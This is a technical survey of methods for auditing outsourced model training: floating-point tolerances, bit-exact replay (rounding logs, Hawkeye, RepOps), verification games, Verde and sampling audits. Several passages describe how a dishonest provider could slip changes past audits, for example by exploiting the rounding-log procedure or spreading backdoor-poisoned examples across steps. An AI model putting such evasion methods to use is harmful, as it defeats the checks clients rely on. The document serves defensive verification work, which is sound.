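The methods so far compare models after one or more complete training steps. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the result of each operation inside a model, such as one matrix multiplication. The provider runs a model on a client's input and commits to the output. Anyone who doubts the output can repeat the computation. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance, a search finds the first operation where the two sides disagree. Both sides agree on the inputs to that operation, so the tolerance only has to cover the rounding inside it.

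This allows a much more principled choice of tolerance. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the theory of floating-point arithmetic gives a worst-case limit on the difference between the computed sum $\hat{s}$ and the exact sum $s$:

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku}$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for FP32. A machine that follows the standard and computes the sum faithfully cannot exceed this limit, whatever order it adds in. But the limit assumes that all rounding errors push the result in the same direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and $\gamma_k$ can be replaced by about $4u\sqrt{k}$ with at least 99.93% confidence. For a sum of 10,000 numbers, the worst-case factor is about 0.0006 and the probabilistic one is about 0.000024, which is 25 times smaller.

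Yao and colleagues also set tolerances by measurement. They ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, and recorded how much each operation's results differed between every pair of GPUs. For each operation, they took the largest difference at each of several percentiles and tripled it as a safety margin. Using percentiles prevents a provider from treating a difference that is normal for a few numbers as normal for all of them. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

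They then tested whether a cheating provider could change the model's answer while staying within each kind of tolerance. The simulated provider had full knowledge of the model and the limits, and made small changes to the intermediate results to produce a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded, with ranges covering groups of wrong answers sorted by how likely each answer was under the model before the changes.

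| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case limit | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic limit | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured differences, even when loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2.4% figure in Yao and colleagues' summary is for the probabilistic limit. Under the worst-case limit, the only one of the three that can never reject an honest machine, the provider could change BERT's answer more than half the time in one group. The measured tolerances stopped every attempt, and none of 1,000 honest runs per model triggered a false alarm. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one kind of search failed. The measured tolerances also require a small committee to repeat the disputed operation and vote, and the verdict is reliable only if most members are honest.

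All of these tests used finished models. Yao and colleagues describe their method as relevant to outsourced training too, but they didn't test it on a training run. In training, deviations that the auditor accepts carry over to the next step and can add up, whereas a model answering questions starts each one from the original weights. Yao and colleagues found that honest errors stayed roughly level from the first operation in a model to the last, but that is little evidence of how errors change from one training step to the next.

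The measured tolerances might also go out of date during training, because they came from models with fixed weights. Training changes the weights continually, and Fang and colleagues point out that the noise depends on the weights. An auditor would have to measure the tolerances again at various points in the run, and those measurements would have to cover the operations that compute gradients and update the optimizer.

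Lower-precision number formats also make a tolerance harder to set. Yao and colleagues used FP32, but developers often train in BF16, where a single rounding can change a number by about 0.4%. With that value of $u$, the worst-case formula gives no limit once a sum contains 256 additions. GPUs usually add BF16 products in a more precise format, which reduces the error, but the tolerance would still have to allow for rounding the result.

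### How large a change a tolerance can exclude

A tolerance can exclude a change only if the change is clearly larger than honest error. The start-up's batches contain 100 examples, and with simple gradient descent the update follows the average of their gradients. If the provider replaces one example with another, the average changes by

$$\frac{g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}}{100}$$

The gradients of individual examples partly cancel when averaged, so each is usually longer than the average. Replacing one example will therefore probably change the update by at least 1% of its length. An auditor who replays that step with a tolerance of 0.1% of the update's length should notice the change, but might miss it with a tolerance of 10%. A tolerance equal to the update's length could let through a batch with many replaced examples. The smallest tolerance the start-up's auditor can use depends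 on the honest error between the GPUs involved, which would be fairly easy to measure by repeating a few hundred steps on both.

Larger departures from the recipe are easier to exclude. If the provider that does 500 steps of real work instead of 3,000 has to hand over a checkpoint every 100 steps, at most five of the 30 stretches can be genuine. An auditor who replays three stretches at random would find all three genuine about once in 400 tries. A tolerance well below the distance the weights normally move in 100 steps would be enough, so the auditor wouldn't need to know the exact distribution of the rounding errors.

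Even under a tight tolerance, a provider could slowly push the model in a direction of its choosing. In the classifier that Jia and colleagues used for Proof-of-Learning, the honest error in a single step was only about 0.001 of the distance between unrelated models. If the tolerance were set at that level, a provider that shifted the model by the full amount in the same direction at every step would cover that distance in about 1,000 of the 78,000 steps and pass every check, as long as the shifts didn't fade. A lower tolerance would make honest providers fail unless their results could first be made to agree more closely.

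## Making a second run match bit for bit

If an honest second run always reproduced the provider's weights exactly, the start-up's auditor could set the tolerance to zero. The provider would have no margin in which to hide changes, and the auditor could compare 32-byte hashes instead of 840-gigabyte checkpoints. Deterministic settings are enough for an exact match if the auditor has the same type of GPU in the same arrangement. For auditors with different hardware, researchers have tried recording how the provider rounded, simulating the provider's chip, and rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order on every machine.

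### Recording how the provider rounded

At first, results from two types of GPU differ only in the last few digits. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both sides compute in FP64, which stores 52 mantissa bits, and round the output of every layer to FP32, which stores 23. They do this in the forward pass and when computing gradients. The differences between the GPUs usually stay within the 29 extra bits, so rounding removes them and the next layer starts from identical numbers.

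Occasionally the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Just above 1, neighbouring FP32 numbers are $u = 2^{-23}$ apart, or about 0.00000012. A value less than halfway from 1 to $1 + u$ rounds down, and a value more than halfway rounds up. Suppose the two GPUs get

$$\text{provider: } 1 + 0.5000001\,u \;\to\; 1 + u \qquad\qquad \text{auditor: } 1 + 0.4999999\,u \;\to\; 1$$

Rounding has increased the difference between the results from a five-millionth of $u$ to a whole $u$. Later steps can make this difference grow, as in ordinary training, and the hashes will almost certainly never match again.

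The provider prevents this by keeping a log with one entry for every number it rounds. Here the entry is "up". The auditor reads it, sees that its own value rounded down, and replaces that value with the next FP32 number above. Both sides then continue with $1 + u$.

Logging every rounding direction would cause new errors. Suppose the provider gets $1 + 0.0000001u$ and the auditor gets $1 - 0.0000001u$. Both round to 1, but the provider rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An entry of "down" would make the auditor round to the next number below 1. The provider therefore logs "ignore" unless its value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to. The threshold is at least a quarter of the spacing between FP32 numbers, and Srivastava and colleagues tune it for each kind of layer.

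They tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from random weights for 100 epochs, and by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare for one epoch. With the log, the provider's and auditor's weights matched exactly for every pairing of an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti, whereas with rounding alone the weights diverged.

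Keeping the log made a training step 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider, and reading it made the step 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. A ResNet-50 step went from 24 seconds to 28 for the provider and 31 for the auditor. However, Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes, and they list the slowness of higher precision as a separate limitation. The baseline may already have run in FP64, since 24 seconds is very slow for a batch of 64 small images. If so, these ratios exclude the slowdown from FP64 itself, which may be the largest because all three cards compute in FP64 at 1/32 of their FP32 speed or less.

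The log is also large. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte ($3^5 = 243$, and a byte can hold 256 values). This packing shrinks the log for one ResNet-50 step from 456 megabytes to 105, and ordinary file compression brings it down to 96. With 50,000 images, batches of 64 and 100 epochs, the run has 78,125 steps:

$$78{,}125 \times 96 \text{ MB} \approx 7.5 \text{ TB}$$

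The finished model's weights take up about 92 megabytes, less than the log for a single step. Language models have smaller logs relative to their weights because they compute fewer values per weight. The GPT-2 log takes 20 megabytes per step, or about 43 gigabytes for the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's full training state at every step would take 140 times as much space.

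The start-up's log would still be very large. The number of values a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) grows roughly with its number of layers times its width. By that measure, Llama-70b computes about 71 times as many values per token as GPT-2, which suggests about 2.8 megabytes of log per token. If the start-up's examples average 500 tokens, the log for three epochs over 100,000 examples would take up about 420 terabytes. That is a sixth of the storage needed to save a checkpoint at every step, but the provider would have to send the whole log to the auditor.

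### How much freedom the log gives a provider

A dishonest provider might try to choose the rounding decisions that the auditor copies. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the provider could select from only a few models this way, because the auditor makes few corrections. For ResNet-50, the auditor made about 15 corrections per step in the forward pass and 10 in the gradient computation, out of roughly 456 million logged values.

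Over a whole run, the corrections add up:

$$25 \times 78{,}125 \approx 1.95 \text{ million}$$

If each of these corrections could take either of two values, the provider would have $2^{1{,}950{,}000}$ possible models to choose from, a number with about 587,000 digits. For GPT-2's shorter run, with about 45,000 corrections, the number of possible models would still have more than 13,000 digits. The number of possible models therefore offers little protection. It matters more that the provider can't search through them all, and that each choice changes one value by only one unit in its last place.

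The argument also assumes that the auditor copies the provider only when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. The published audit algorithm doesn't check this. For its own value $x$ and a log entry, the auditor uses

$$\begin{cases} \text{the next number above } x & \text{if the entry is "up" and } x \text{ would round down} \\ \text{the next number below } x & \text{if the entry is "down" and } x \text{ would round up} \\ x \text{ rounded normally} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

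An honest provider applies the threshold when it writes the log, but the auditor doesn't apply one when reading it. Suppose the auditor computes $1 + 0.01u$, which is far from the boundary. If the log entry is "up", the auditor still changes the value to $1 + u$. A dishonest provider can therefore write "up", use $1 + u$ in its own run, and produce a matching hash.

The provider can therefore choose the rounding of nearly all 456 million values in a step, not just 25 of them. This is close to picking every rounding separately, which lets deliberate errors add up fastest. Each choice still changes a value by only about one part in ten million. These changes may well be too small to plant a backdoor, but matching hashes under the published procedure don't rule one out.

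Adding a distance check would give only limited protection. Srivastava and colleagues found that two honest GPUs could round a convolution's output differently even when the result was almost a fifth of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers away from the rounding boundary. If outputs are spread evenly across that gap, about 39% of them lie that close to the boundary. The corresponding figure is about 7% for linear layers and 0.2% for normalisation layers, which only rescale their inputs. An auditor who allowed for the worst honest case would leave many convolution outputs open to manipulation.

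Counting corrections is simpler and much stricter. If the auditor rejected every ResNet-50 step with more than 50 corrections, a provider could force at most about one rounding in nine million. An auditor with the same type of GPU as the provider could be even stricter, because an honest log would then cause no corrections.

Coarser rounding could make the log unnecessary. Srivastava and colleagues dropped up to six more bits after each layer without changing accuracy, but training took longer. The table shows the sum of the average corrections per step in the forward pass and the gradient computation.

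| Extra bits dropped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 21 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping one bit doubles the distance between rounding boundaries, so about half as many results should straddle a boundary. The ResNet-50 figures follow this pattern closely at first, then fall to zero at four bits, where continued halving would give about 1.6. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the coarsest rounding removed all hardware differences in their tasks. But if the halving continued, there would still be about 0.4 corrections per step with six bits dropped, or 30,000 over the full run. Missing one of them is enough to break the match, so an auditor should count corrections over a complete run before doing without the log. If the count is zero, the provider has no rounding decisions left to manipulate.

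These results may not carry over to the number formats that developers use for large models. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the errors will stay within the extra bits. A provider that trains in BF16 could compute in FP32 and round down to BF16, but this leaves only 16 extra bits instead of 29. If the errors are equally large relative to the last digit, results would straddle a rounding boundary about 8,000 ($2^{13}$) times as often. ResNet-50 would then need around 200,000 corrections per step, which would make cheating much easier to hide.

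### Simulating the provider's chip

Badash and colleagues designed Hawkeye so that the provider trains as usual and the auditor does all the extra work. They worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add and round numbers, then wrote a program that does the same on a CPU.

A Tensor Core instruction multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each output is the sum of 17 terms: 16 products and the previous total. To find the order of addition, Badash and colleagues set half of a subset of the terms to $2^{20}$ and the other half to $-2^{20}$, so that the subset cancels to zero. They set the remaining terms to $2^{-20}$, about a millionth. A number with 24 significant bits can't hold both sizes, so a small term is lost if it is added to a large one before the large ones cancel.

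They then replace the subset with zeros and run the sum again. If the result is the same, no small term was lost, so the chip must add that subset by itself before including anything else. Repeating this for every subset reveals the groups.

On the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the chip first adds the previous total $c$ and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to the result. On the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it adds all 17 terms together:

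$$\text{Ampere: } \big[[c + p_1 + \dots + p_8] + p_9 + \dots + p_{16}\big] \qquad \text{Hopper: } [c + p_1 + \dots + p_{16}]$$

Within each bracket, the chip shifts every term to the scale of the largest one, cuts off the digits that no longer fit, and adds what remains. Suppose $p_1 = 2^{20}$, $p_2 = -2^{20}$, $p_9 = 2^{-20}$, and all other terms are zero. On Ampere, the two large terms cancel before the small one is added, so the answer should be $2^{-20}$. On Hopper, the small term is in the same bracket as the large ones and is cut off entirely, so the answer should be 0.

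Similar tests show how many digits the chip keeps and whether it rounds or cuts off the rest. Badash and colleagues add 1, −1 and a third term, and shrink the third term until the sum is 0. On Ampere, $2^{-24}$ survives. A term three quarters that size gives 0, although rounding to nearest would give $2^{-24}$, so the chip cuts off the extra digits. Hopper does the same but keeps one more bit. A program that added the terms in the right order but used a processor's usual rounding would therefore get different results.

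The simulator matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random pairs of 16-by-16 blocks. Badash and colleagues also report exact results for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The larger test matters because multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 17 million block operations, and a test of 100,000 random blocks could easily miss a fault that affects one block in a million. They tested special cases such as overflow separately. Their tests covered the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats, though not every combination.

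The main practical obstacle is speed. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 47 to 53 seconds in a 16-bit format and about 41 seconds in FP8. An H100 does it in a fraction of a millisecond. If the start-up's examples average 500 tokens, one training step takes about as much arithmetic as 150,000 of these multiplications, so it would take one M4 Pro about three months.

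Badash and colleagues argue that slow replay is acceptable because an auditor needs to do it only once, and they expect a GPU version to be faster. For now, the simulator is better suited to settling a dispute about one multiplication than to repeating a run.

The simulator also covers only part of what the auditor needs to know. A large matrix multiplication consists of many block operations, and NVIDIA's library determines how to divide the work and in which order to combine the pieces. Badash and colleagues tested their simulator against their own small programs, which call the Tensor Core instruction directly. To simulate the provider's real software, the auditor needs to know the library's order of work for every matrix size as well as the type of GPU. Convolutions and attention require further reverse engineering, which Badash and colleagues leave to future work, along with whole models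 and training on several machines. The provider must also train deterministically, because otherwise there is no fixed order to simulate.

### Fixing the order of every sum

RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, takes the opposite approach and replaces the operations themselves. Arun and colleagues introduced it together with Verde. For matrix multiplication, they rely on the fact that each output is a separate sum:

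$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

The GPU can compute the outputs $C_{ij}$ in any order, because none depends on another. Only the additions over $k$ need a fixed order, so RepOps does these one after another. A product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices has almost 17 million outputs, enough to keep thousands of cores busy, but small matrices leave many cores idle. RepOps took about three times as long as PyTorch in FP32 on 256-by-256 matrices. On large matrices, it took only about 35% longer on a T4 GPU and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090.

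Where chips follow different conventions, RepOps adopts one that all of them can follow. It turns subnormal numbers into zero everywhere, as Apple GPUs do, forbids fused multiply-adds, and computes each random number from its position in the list. Averages can also differ in the last digit, because an ordinary processor divides by six while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. Donaghy and colleagues made every machine multiply when they used RepOps to train Open-1B.

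To keep the data order independent of the cluster's size, Donaghy and colleagues define the training text as one long sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before the software divides anything among GPUs. Window $m$ then goes to GPU number

$$r = m \bmod R$$

where $R$ is the number of GPUs. With 48 GPUs, window 130 goes to GPU 34, and with 32 GPUs it goes to GPU 2, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same place in the sequence. Small details can break this. Python's built-in hash of a text, for instance, can change every time the program starts, so Donaghy and colleagues shuffle each data source using a SHA-256 hash of its name instead.

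To add the gradients in a fixed order, the GPUs inside each machine first exchange pieces of them without adding anything, and each GPU then adds the pieces it received in order of GPU number. Across the six machines, the software adds the totals in pairs:

$$\big((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\big) + (g_5 + g_6)$$

An auditor who repeats a step on one device groups the gradient additions as the original run did. The auditor can add each machine's total to the tree as soon as that total is ready, so there is no need to store all six at once. The auditor needs to know the original cluster's layout, because the grouping depends on it.

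Based on the published speeds, repeating a typical Open-1B step on a single H100 should take about 15 minutes, and repeating the whole run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each repeat a few steps. They released a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, so an auditor who wants to check a step just before the next checkpoint presumably has to repeat all the steps since the previous one, which takes about a day. The start-up's model is harder to audit this way because its 840 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state don't fit on one GPU.

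The training run itself gave some evidence that the method works. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and after each restart the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. However, they made these comparisons on the same cluster that ran the training. The audit software also supports Apple GPUs, ordinary processors and consumer NVIDIA cards, but the team doesn't report how many steps outside auditors have repeated on them.

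### What the fixed order cost Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimised PyTorch version of the same model. The PyTorch version trained in BF16, while Open-1B did most of its matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers (int8). The table also includes RepOps in BF16. These figures exclude the time to hash the training state.

| Machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, int8 | PyTorch's lead over int8 |
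|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 tokens/s | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

The gap is smaller with more machines mainly because PyTorch spends a larger share of its time waiting for a slow network. Hashing adds about six seconds to every step, and an auditor needs those hashes to check anything between checkpoints. With hashing on, as in the released run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, and PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the time hashing adds by doing it on the GPU.

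When both use BF16, PyTorch is 12.2 times as fast as RepOps on one machine. Integers help because computers add them exactly as long as the total fits, so the order of addition doesn't matter and RepOps can use the Tensor Cores freely. But training with 8-bit integers also changes the model. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's training loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a PyTorch version with the same design, data and data order. Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, so the reduced precision seems to have raised the loss about as much as training on eight times as much data lowered it. The higher loss is an indirect result of making training reproducible, because Donaghy and colleagues chose integers to avoid the slower BF16 version.

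Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averages 31.9. OLMo 2 trained on ten times as much text, which may explain most of the difference without RepOps being a factor. Open-1B scored higher on one benchmark of school science questions, 36.2 to 26.1.

The slowdown looks much worse than the overhead of around 60% that Arun and colleagues report in the 2025 Verde paper for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Arun and colleagues used one A100 GPU and ran both PyTorch and RepOps in FP32, where PyTorch can't use the fast 16-bit mode of the Tensor Cores. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a PyTorch version that had the advantage of Tensor Cores, which Badash and colleagues put at a factor of ten or more for some calculations.

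Even in FP32, the 60% slowdown was one of the better results. More precisely, training that model took 67% longer on the A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer, even though it updated only a small set of added weights. The Open-1B comparison is a better guide for the start-up, because its provider would normally train in a 16-bit format. If the ordinary run cost $10,000, the Open-1B ratios would raise the price to between $52,000 and $68,000, before paying an auditor. The ratio could be lower for a 70-billion-parameter model with larger matrices, but nobody has measured it.

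Much of this overhead seems to come from supporting very different types of hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core: Black-Box Reconstruction, Compiler Enforcement, and Static Verification* (2026) is closer to Hawkeye in that it studies the chip's own behaviour. It reports that a fixed order reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% in an earlier project for running finished language models. It also notes that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, has a fully deterministic training system. Such a system may be enough for a client whose auditor has the same type of GPU as the provider.

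A newer result suggests that even runs on different manufacturers' hardware could be made to match with little overhead. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often at a higher speed than ordinary BF16 training. It uses MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each small block of numbers a shared scale. It keeps the blocks fixed and merges partial sums exactly, so the result is the same however the cluster divides the work, and an auditor wouldn't have to copy the provider's layout. Some of the speed must come from the four-bit format, and a comparison with ordinary MXFP4 training would show more clearly how much reproducibility slows training. The client would also have to accept a model trained at such low precision.

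### What each method asks the client to trust

| | Rounding log | Hawkeye | RepOps and Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to training | Compute in FP64, round after every layer, save a log | None, if the run is already deterministic | Replace the operations, data loader and communication |
| Cost | Provider's steps 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditor's 1.3–1.7 times, perhaps without the cost of FP64; 96 MB of log per ResNet-50 step | No extra work for the provider; about 50 seconds per large 16-bit matrix multiplication for the auditor | Throughput 5.2–6.8 times lower than PyTorch, before hashing |
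| Largest model shown | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | None; matrix multiplications only | Open-1B, 1.61 billion parameters |
| Hardware | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU, simulated on a processor | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors |
| What the client must trust | The provider's log, unless the auditor limits corrections | The simulator, and the account of how the provider's software orders its work | The RepOps library |

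The auditor has to trust RepOps, because if the library contained a flaw or a backdoor, both the provider and the auditor would reproduce it and their hashes would still match. Donaghy and colleagues released the training code but describe RepOps as proprietary, which could make it hard for outsiders to inspect. Microsoft's RepDL is an open-source library built on the same principle. An auditor could use a library like it to check individual operations, provided that it followed exactly the same conventions as RepOps.

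Gensyn also has a commercial interest in these results. It runs a marketplace for machine-learning compute, and Arun and colleagues present Verde as a way to check its untrusted suppliers. Ortega, Decker and Boneville promote another Gensyn product to customers who pay someone else to run a model. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, whose speed results are quite unflattering to the company, but independent replays of Open-1B on other hardware would be stronger evidence than further claims from Gensyn.

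The methods also differ in how well they stop a provider from training several times and delivering the result it likes best. With RepOps, a fixed seed and a fixed cluster layout, honest training can produce only one result. With Hawkeye, a provider could still choose among GPU types and software versions, unless the training specification names them. With the rounding log, it can choose among a vast number of results unless the auditor counts corrections.

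## Finding the disputed step, and how many steps to check

If the provider and the auditor can reproduce each other's steps bit for bit, a mismatch means that one of them departed from the training specification. They still have to find the step where it happened, and if nobody wants to pay for a full second run, someone has to decide how many steps to repeat.

Every replay starts from the provider's state, so only a replay that includes the altered step fails. Suppose the provider slips extra examples into the batch at step 40 of the start-up's 3,000-step run and follows the recipe everywhere else. An auditor who repeats only step 1,000 gets a perfect match, because the provider computed that step correctly from the altered weights.

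*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows with a very small model that steps after a faked one can still pass a replay check. The simulated provider invented the result of step 7 in a 20-step run, and a public source of random numbers then selected steps 6, 7 and 13 for checking. Step 7 failed, and steps 6 and 13 passed. If every step from 40 onwards failed its replay, a single random check would expose the start-up's provider 98.7% of the time. Only step 40 fails, so the actual chance is one in 3,000.

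### A verification game with eight checkpoints

An auditor who has repeated the whole run can find the altered step with the verification game, which Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. In the game, two parties disagree about the result of a long computation, and a judge who can check only one step decides between them. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed it for Ethereum, a network that can handle only small computations because its computers all repeat each other's work. They credit the idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who considered a client that gives the same job to several clouds. Srivastava and colleagues adapted the game to training.

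Suppose the start-up's provider saves eight checkpoints, 375 steps apart, and tampers with step 1,700. The auditor's hashes compare with the provider's as follows:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step | 375 | 750 | 1,125 | 1,500 | 1,875 | 2,250 | 2,625 | 3,000 |
| Hashes | match | match | match | match | differ | differ | differ | differ |

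The two sides don't need to exchange the whole row. They build Merkle trees and work down from the roots:

1. The roots differ, so there is a dispute.
2. The hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference is in the second half.
3. The hashes that cover checkpoints 5 and 6 differ, so it is in that pair.
4. The hashes of checkpoint 5 differ, so the dispute is about steps 1,501 to 1,875.

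Both sides accept checkpoint 4. The judge loads it, repeats the next 375 steps according to the training specification, and compares the resulting hash with the one each side claimed. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a judge who could run one epoch, which is enough computing power for this. For a weaker judge, the provider and the auditor can repeat those 375 steps themselves and record a hash after each one. Nine more comparisons then narrow the dispute to step 1,700, and the judge repeats only that step. The search takes 12 comparisons below the root for 3,000 steps and only 22 for three million.

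A provider that knows it will lose might stop answering. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's game, whoever misses a deadline loses immediately, and Srivastava and colleagues likewise treat a refusal to reveal part of the tree as a failed audit. The provider can't safely make up a hash either, because each pair of hashes it reveals has to combine into a parent hash it has already committed to.

The auditor might also lie, for instance because one of the provider's competitors is paying it. If it falsely claims that the provider's checkpoint 5 is wrong, the judge's replay gives the provider's hash and the auditor pays the penalty for a false alarm. Inventing a whole tree doesn't help, because the search still leads to the first invented checkpoint.

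But the game can't expose an auditor who does nothing and reports that all is well. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that a reward for finding errors motivates people only if they expect errors to exist. Their system therefore makes the party doing the work submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. They estimated that this would add 5 to 50 times the price of the task, which would be far too expensive for the start-up. Their system has to work among anonymous strangers, whereas the start-up could hire two auditors it has some reason to trust, since one honest auditor is enough to start a dispute. It could also occasionally test an auditor with a run that contains a known error.

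### From the step to a single operation

A judge without a cluster can't handle even one training step of a 70-billion-parameter model, because the step involves 840 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state. Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, continues the search inside the step. It uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and a judge with little computing power settles any disagreement.

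Verde first finds the disputed step. Each provider saves $N$ checkpoints during training and sends the referee all $N$ hashes at once, because a hundred hashes take up only about three kilobytes. The referee finds the first difference. Both providers then repeat that stretch with $N$ more closely spaced checkpoints, and so on until the checkpoints are one step apart. The share of the run that each provider has to repeat is

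$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

With 20 checkpoints per level this is 5.3%, and with 100 it is 1.01%, which agrees with Arun and colleagues' figures of under 6% and under 1.1%. For the start-up, 20 checkpoints would be 150 steps apart. After a disagreement, each provider would repeat 150 steps, then up to eight of those again. Reducing the repetition requires more storage. Twenty full checkpoints of the start-up's model take up about 17 terabytes, and 100 take up 84.

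The second phase treats the disputed step as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, that covers the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer's update. Each provider repeats the step and records each operation's type, its connections to other operations, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee checks that these records combine into the checkpoint hash the provider gave earlier, so a provider can't change its account between the two phases. The referee then finds the first operation for which the providers' records differ.

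How the referee decides depends on what differs:

- If the providers disagree about the type of operation or its connections, the referee looks at the model the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input that comes from the previous checkpoint, the referee asks for a Merkle proof, which only the provider with the right value can supply. If the input comes from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output, on which both sides already agree.
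- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee computes the operation itself.

Only the last case requires arithmetic on the model's numbers. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

If at least one provider is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept the honest result, however many others cheat. This requirement is much weaker than that of Jia and colleagues' comparison of rival clouds, where nine providers with the same backdoor could outvote eight honest ones. In Verde, the nine would count as a single claim, which would lose. But if every provider is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong weights, there is no dispute. One compromised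 employee at a data centre might corrupt the results of two providers that rent machines there.

The client also has to pay for at least two complete runs. Arun and colleagues expected the total, including the slowdown from RepOps, to stay below ten times the cost of one ordinary run. The later speeds from Open-1B make this look optimistic, since two runs at 5.2 to 6.8 times the ordinary cost would total between 10 and 14 times that cost. Two providers with the same type of GPU in the same arrangement could use deterministic settings instead of RepOps and keep the total close to twice the ordinary cost.

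### Checking a random sample

The start-up might prefer to pay for a few hundred replayed steps. If the provider altered $k$ of $N$ steps, a randomly chosen step is honest with probability $1 - k/N$, so $m$ checks find at least one altered step with probability of about

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

Jin and colleagues give the example of a provider that tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A client who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of catching the tampering. If the provider tampers with just one block, that chance falls to 1%.

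The formula treats the checks as independent, although a sensible auditor never checks the same step twice. The exact probability, which Xia and colleagues use, is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{m} \bigg/ \binom{N}{m}$$

The two formulas agree closely when the sample is a small part of the run. For large samples, the simple one overestimates the number of checks needed. Open-1B had 80,957 steps. If ten of them were altered, a 95% chance of detection would require about 24,300 checks by the simple formula and about 21,000 by the exact one.

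Checks can be converted into GPU-hours using the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine with eight H100s, 42,100 tokens per second without hashing. At that speed, replaying all 400 billion tokens takes about 21,100 GPU-hours, or 0.26 per step on average. The original run used about 32,000 GPU-hours, partly because its six machines had to wait for a slow network and hash every step. The table gives the exact number of checks for a 95% chance of detection, assuming the auditor can replay each sampled step separately.

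| Altered steps in Open-1B | Steps to check | Share of the run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 298 | 0.4% | 78 |
| 100 | 2,390 | 3% | 620 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 26% | 5,500 |
| 1 | 76,900 | 95% | 20,100 |

If the provider alters a fixed percentage of the steps, the number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run. The start-up would need 284 checks if 1% of its 3,000 steps were altered, almost as many as for Open-1B. If the provider alters a fixed number of steps, the auditor has to check a fixed share of the run. For ten altered steps, that share is always about 26%, which is 775 checks for the start-up.

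Sampling therefore works much better against a provider that cuts corners than against one that plants a backdoor. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and the provider puts one in each of 250 Open-1B steps, about 960 checks are enough. If the provider can put all 250 documents in five steps, the auditor has to check 45% of the run. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate steps, but nobody has established a reliable minimum.

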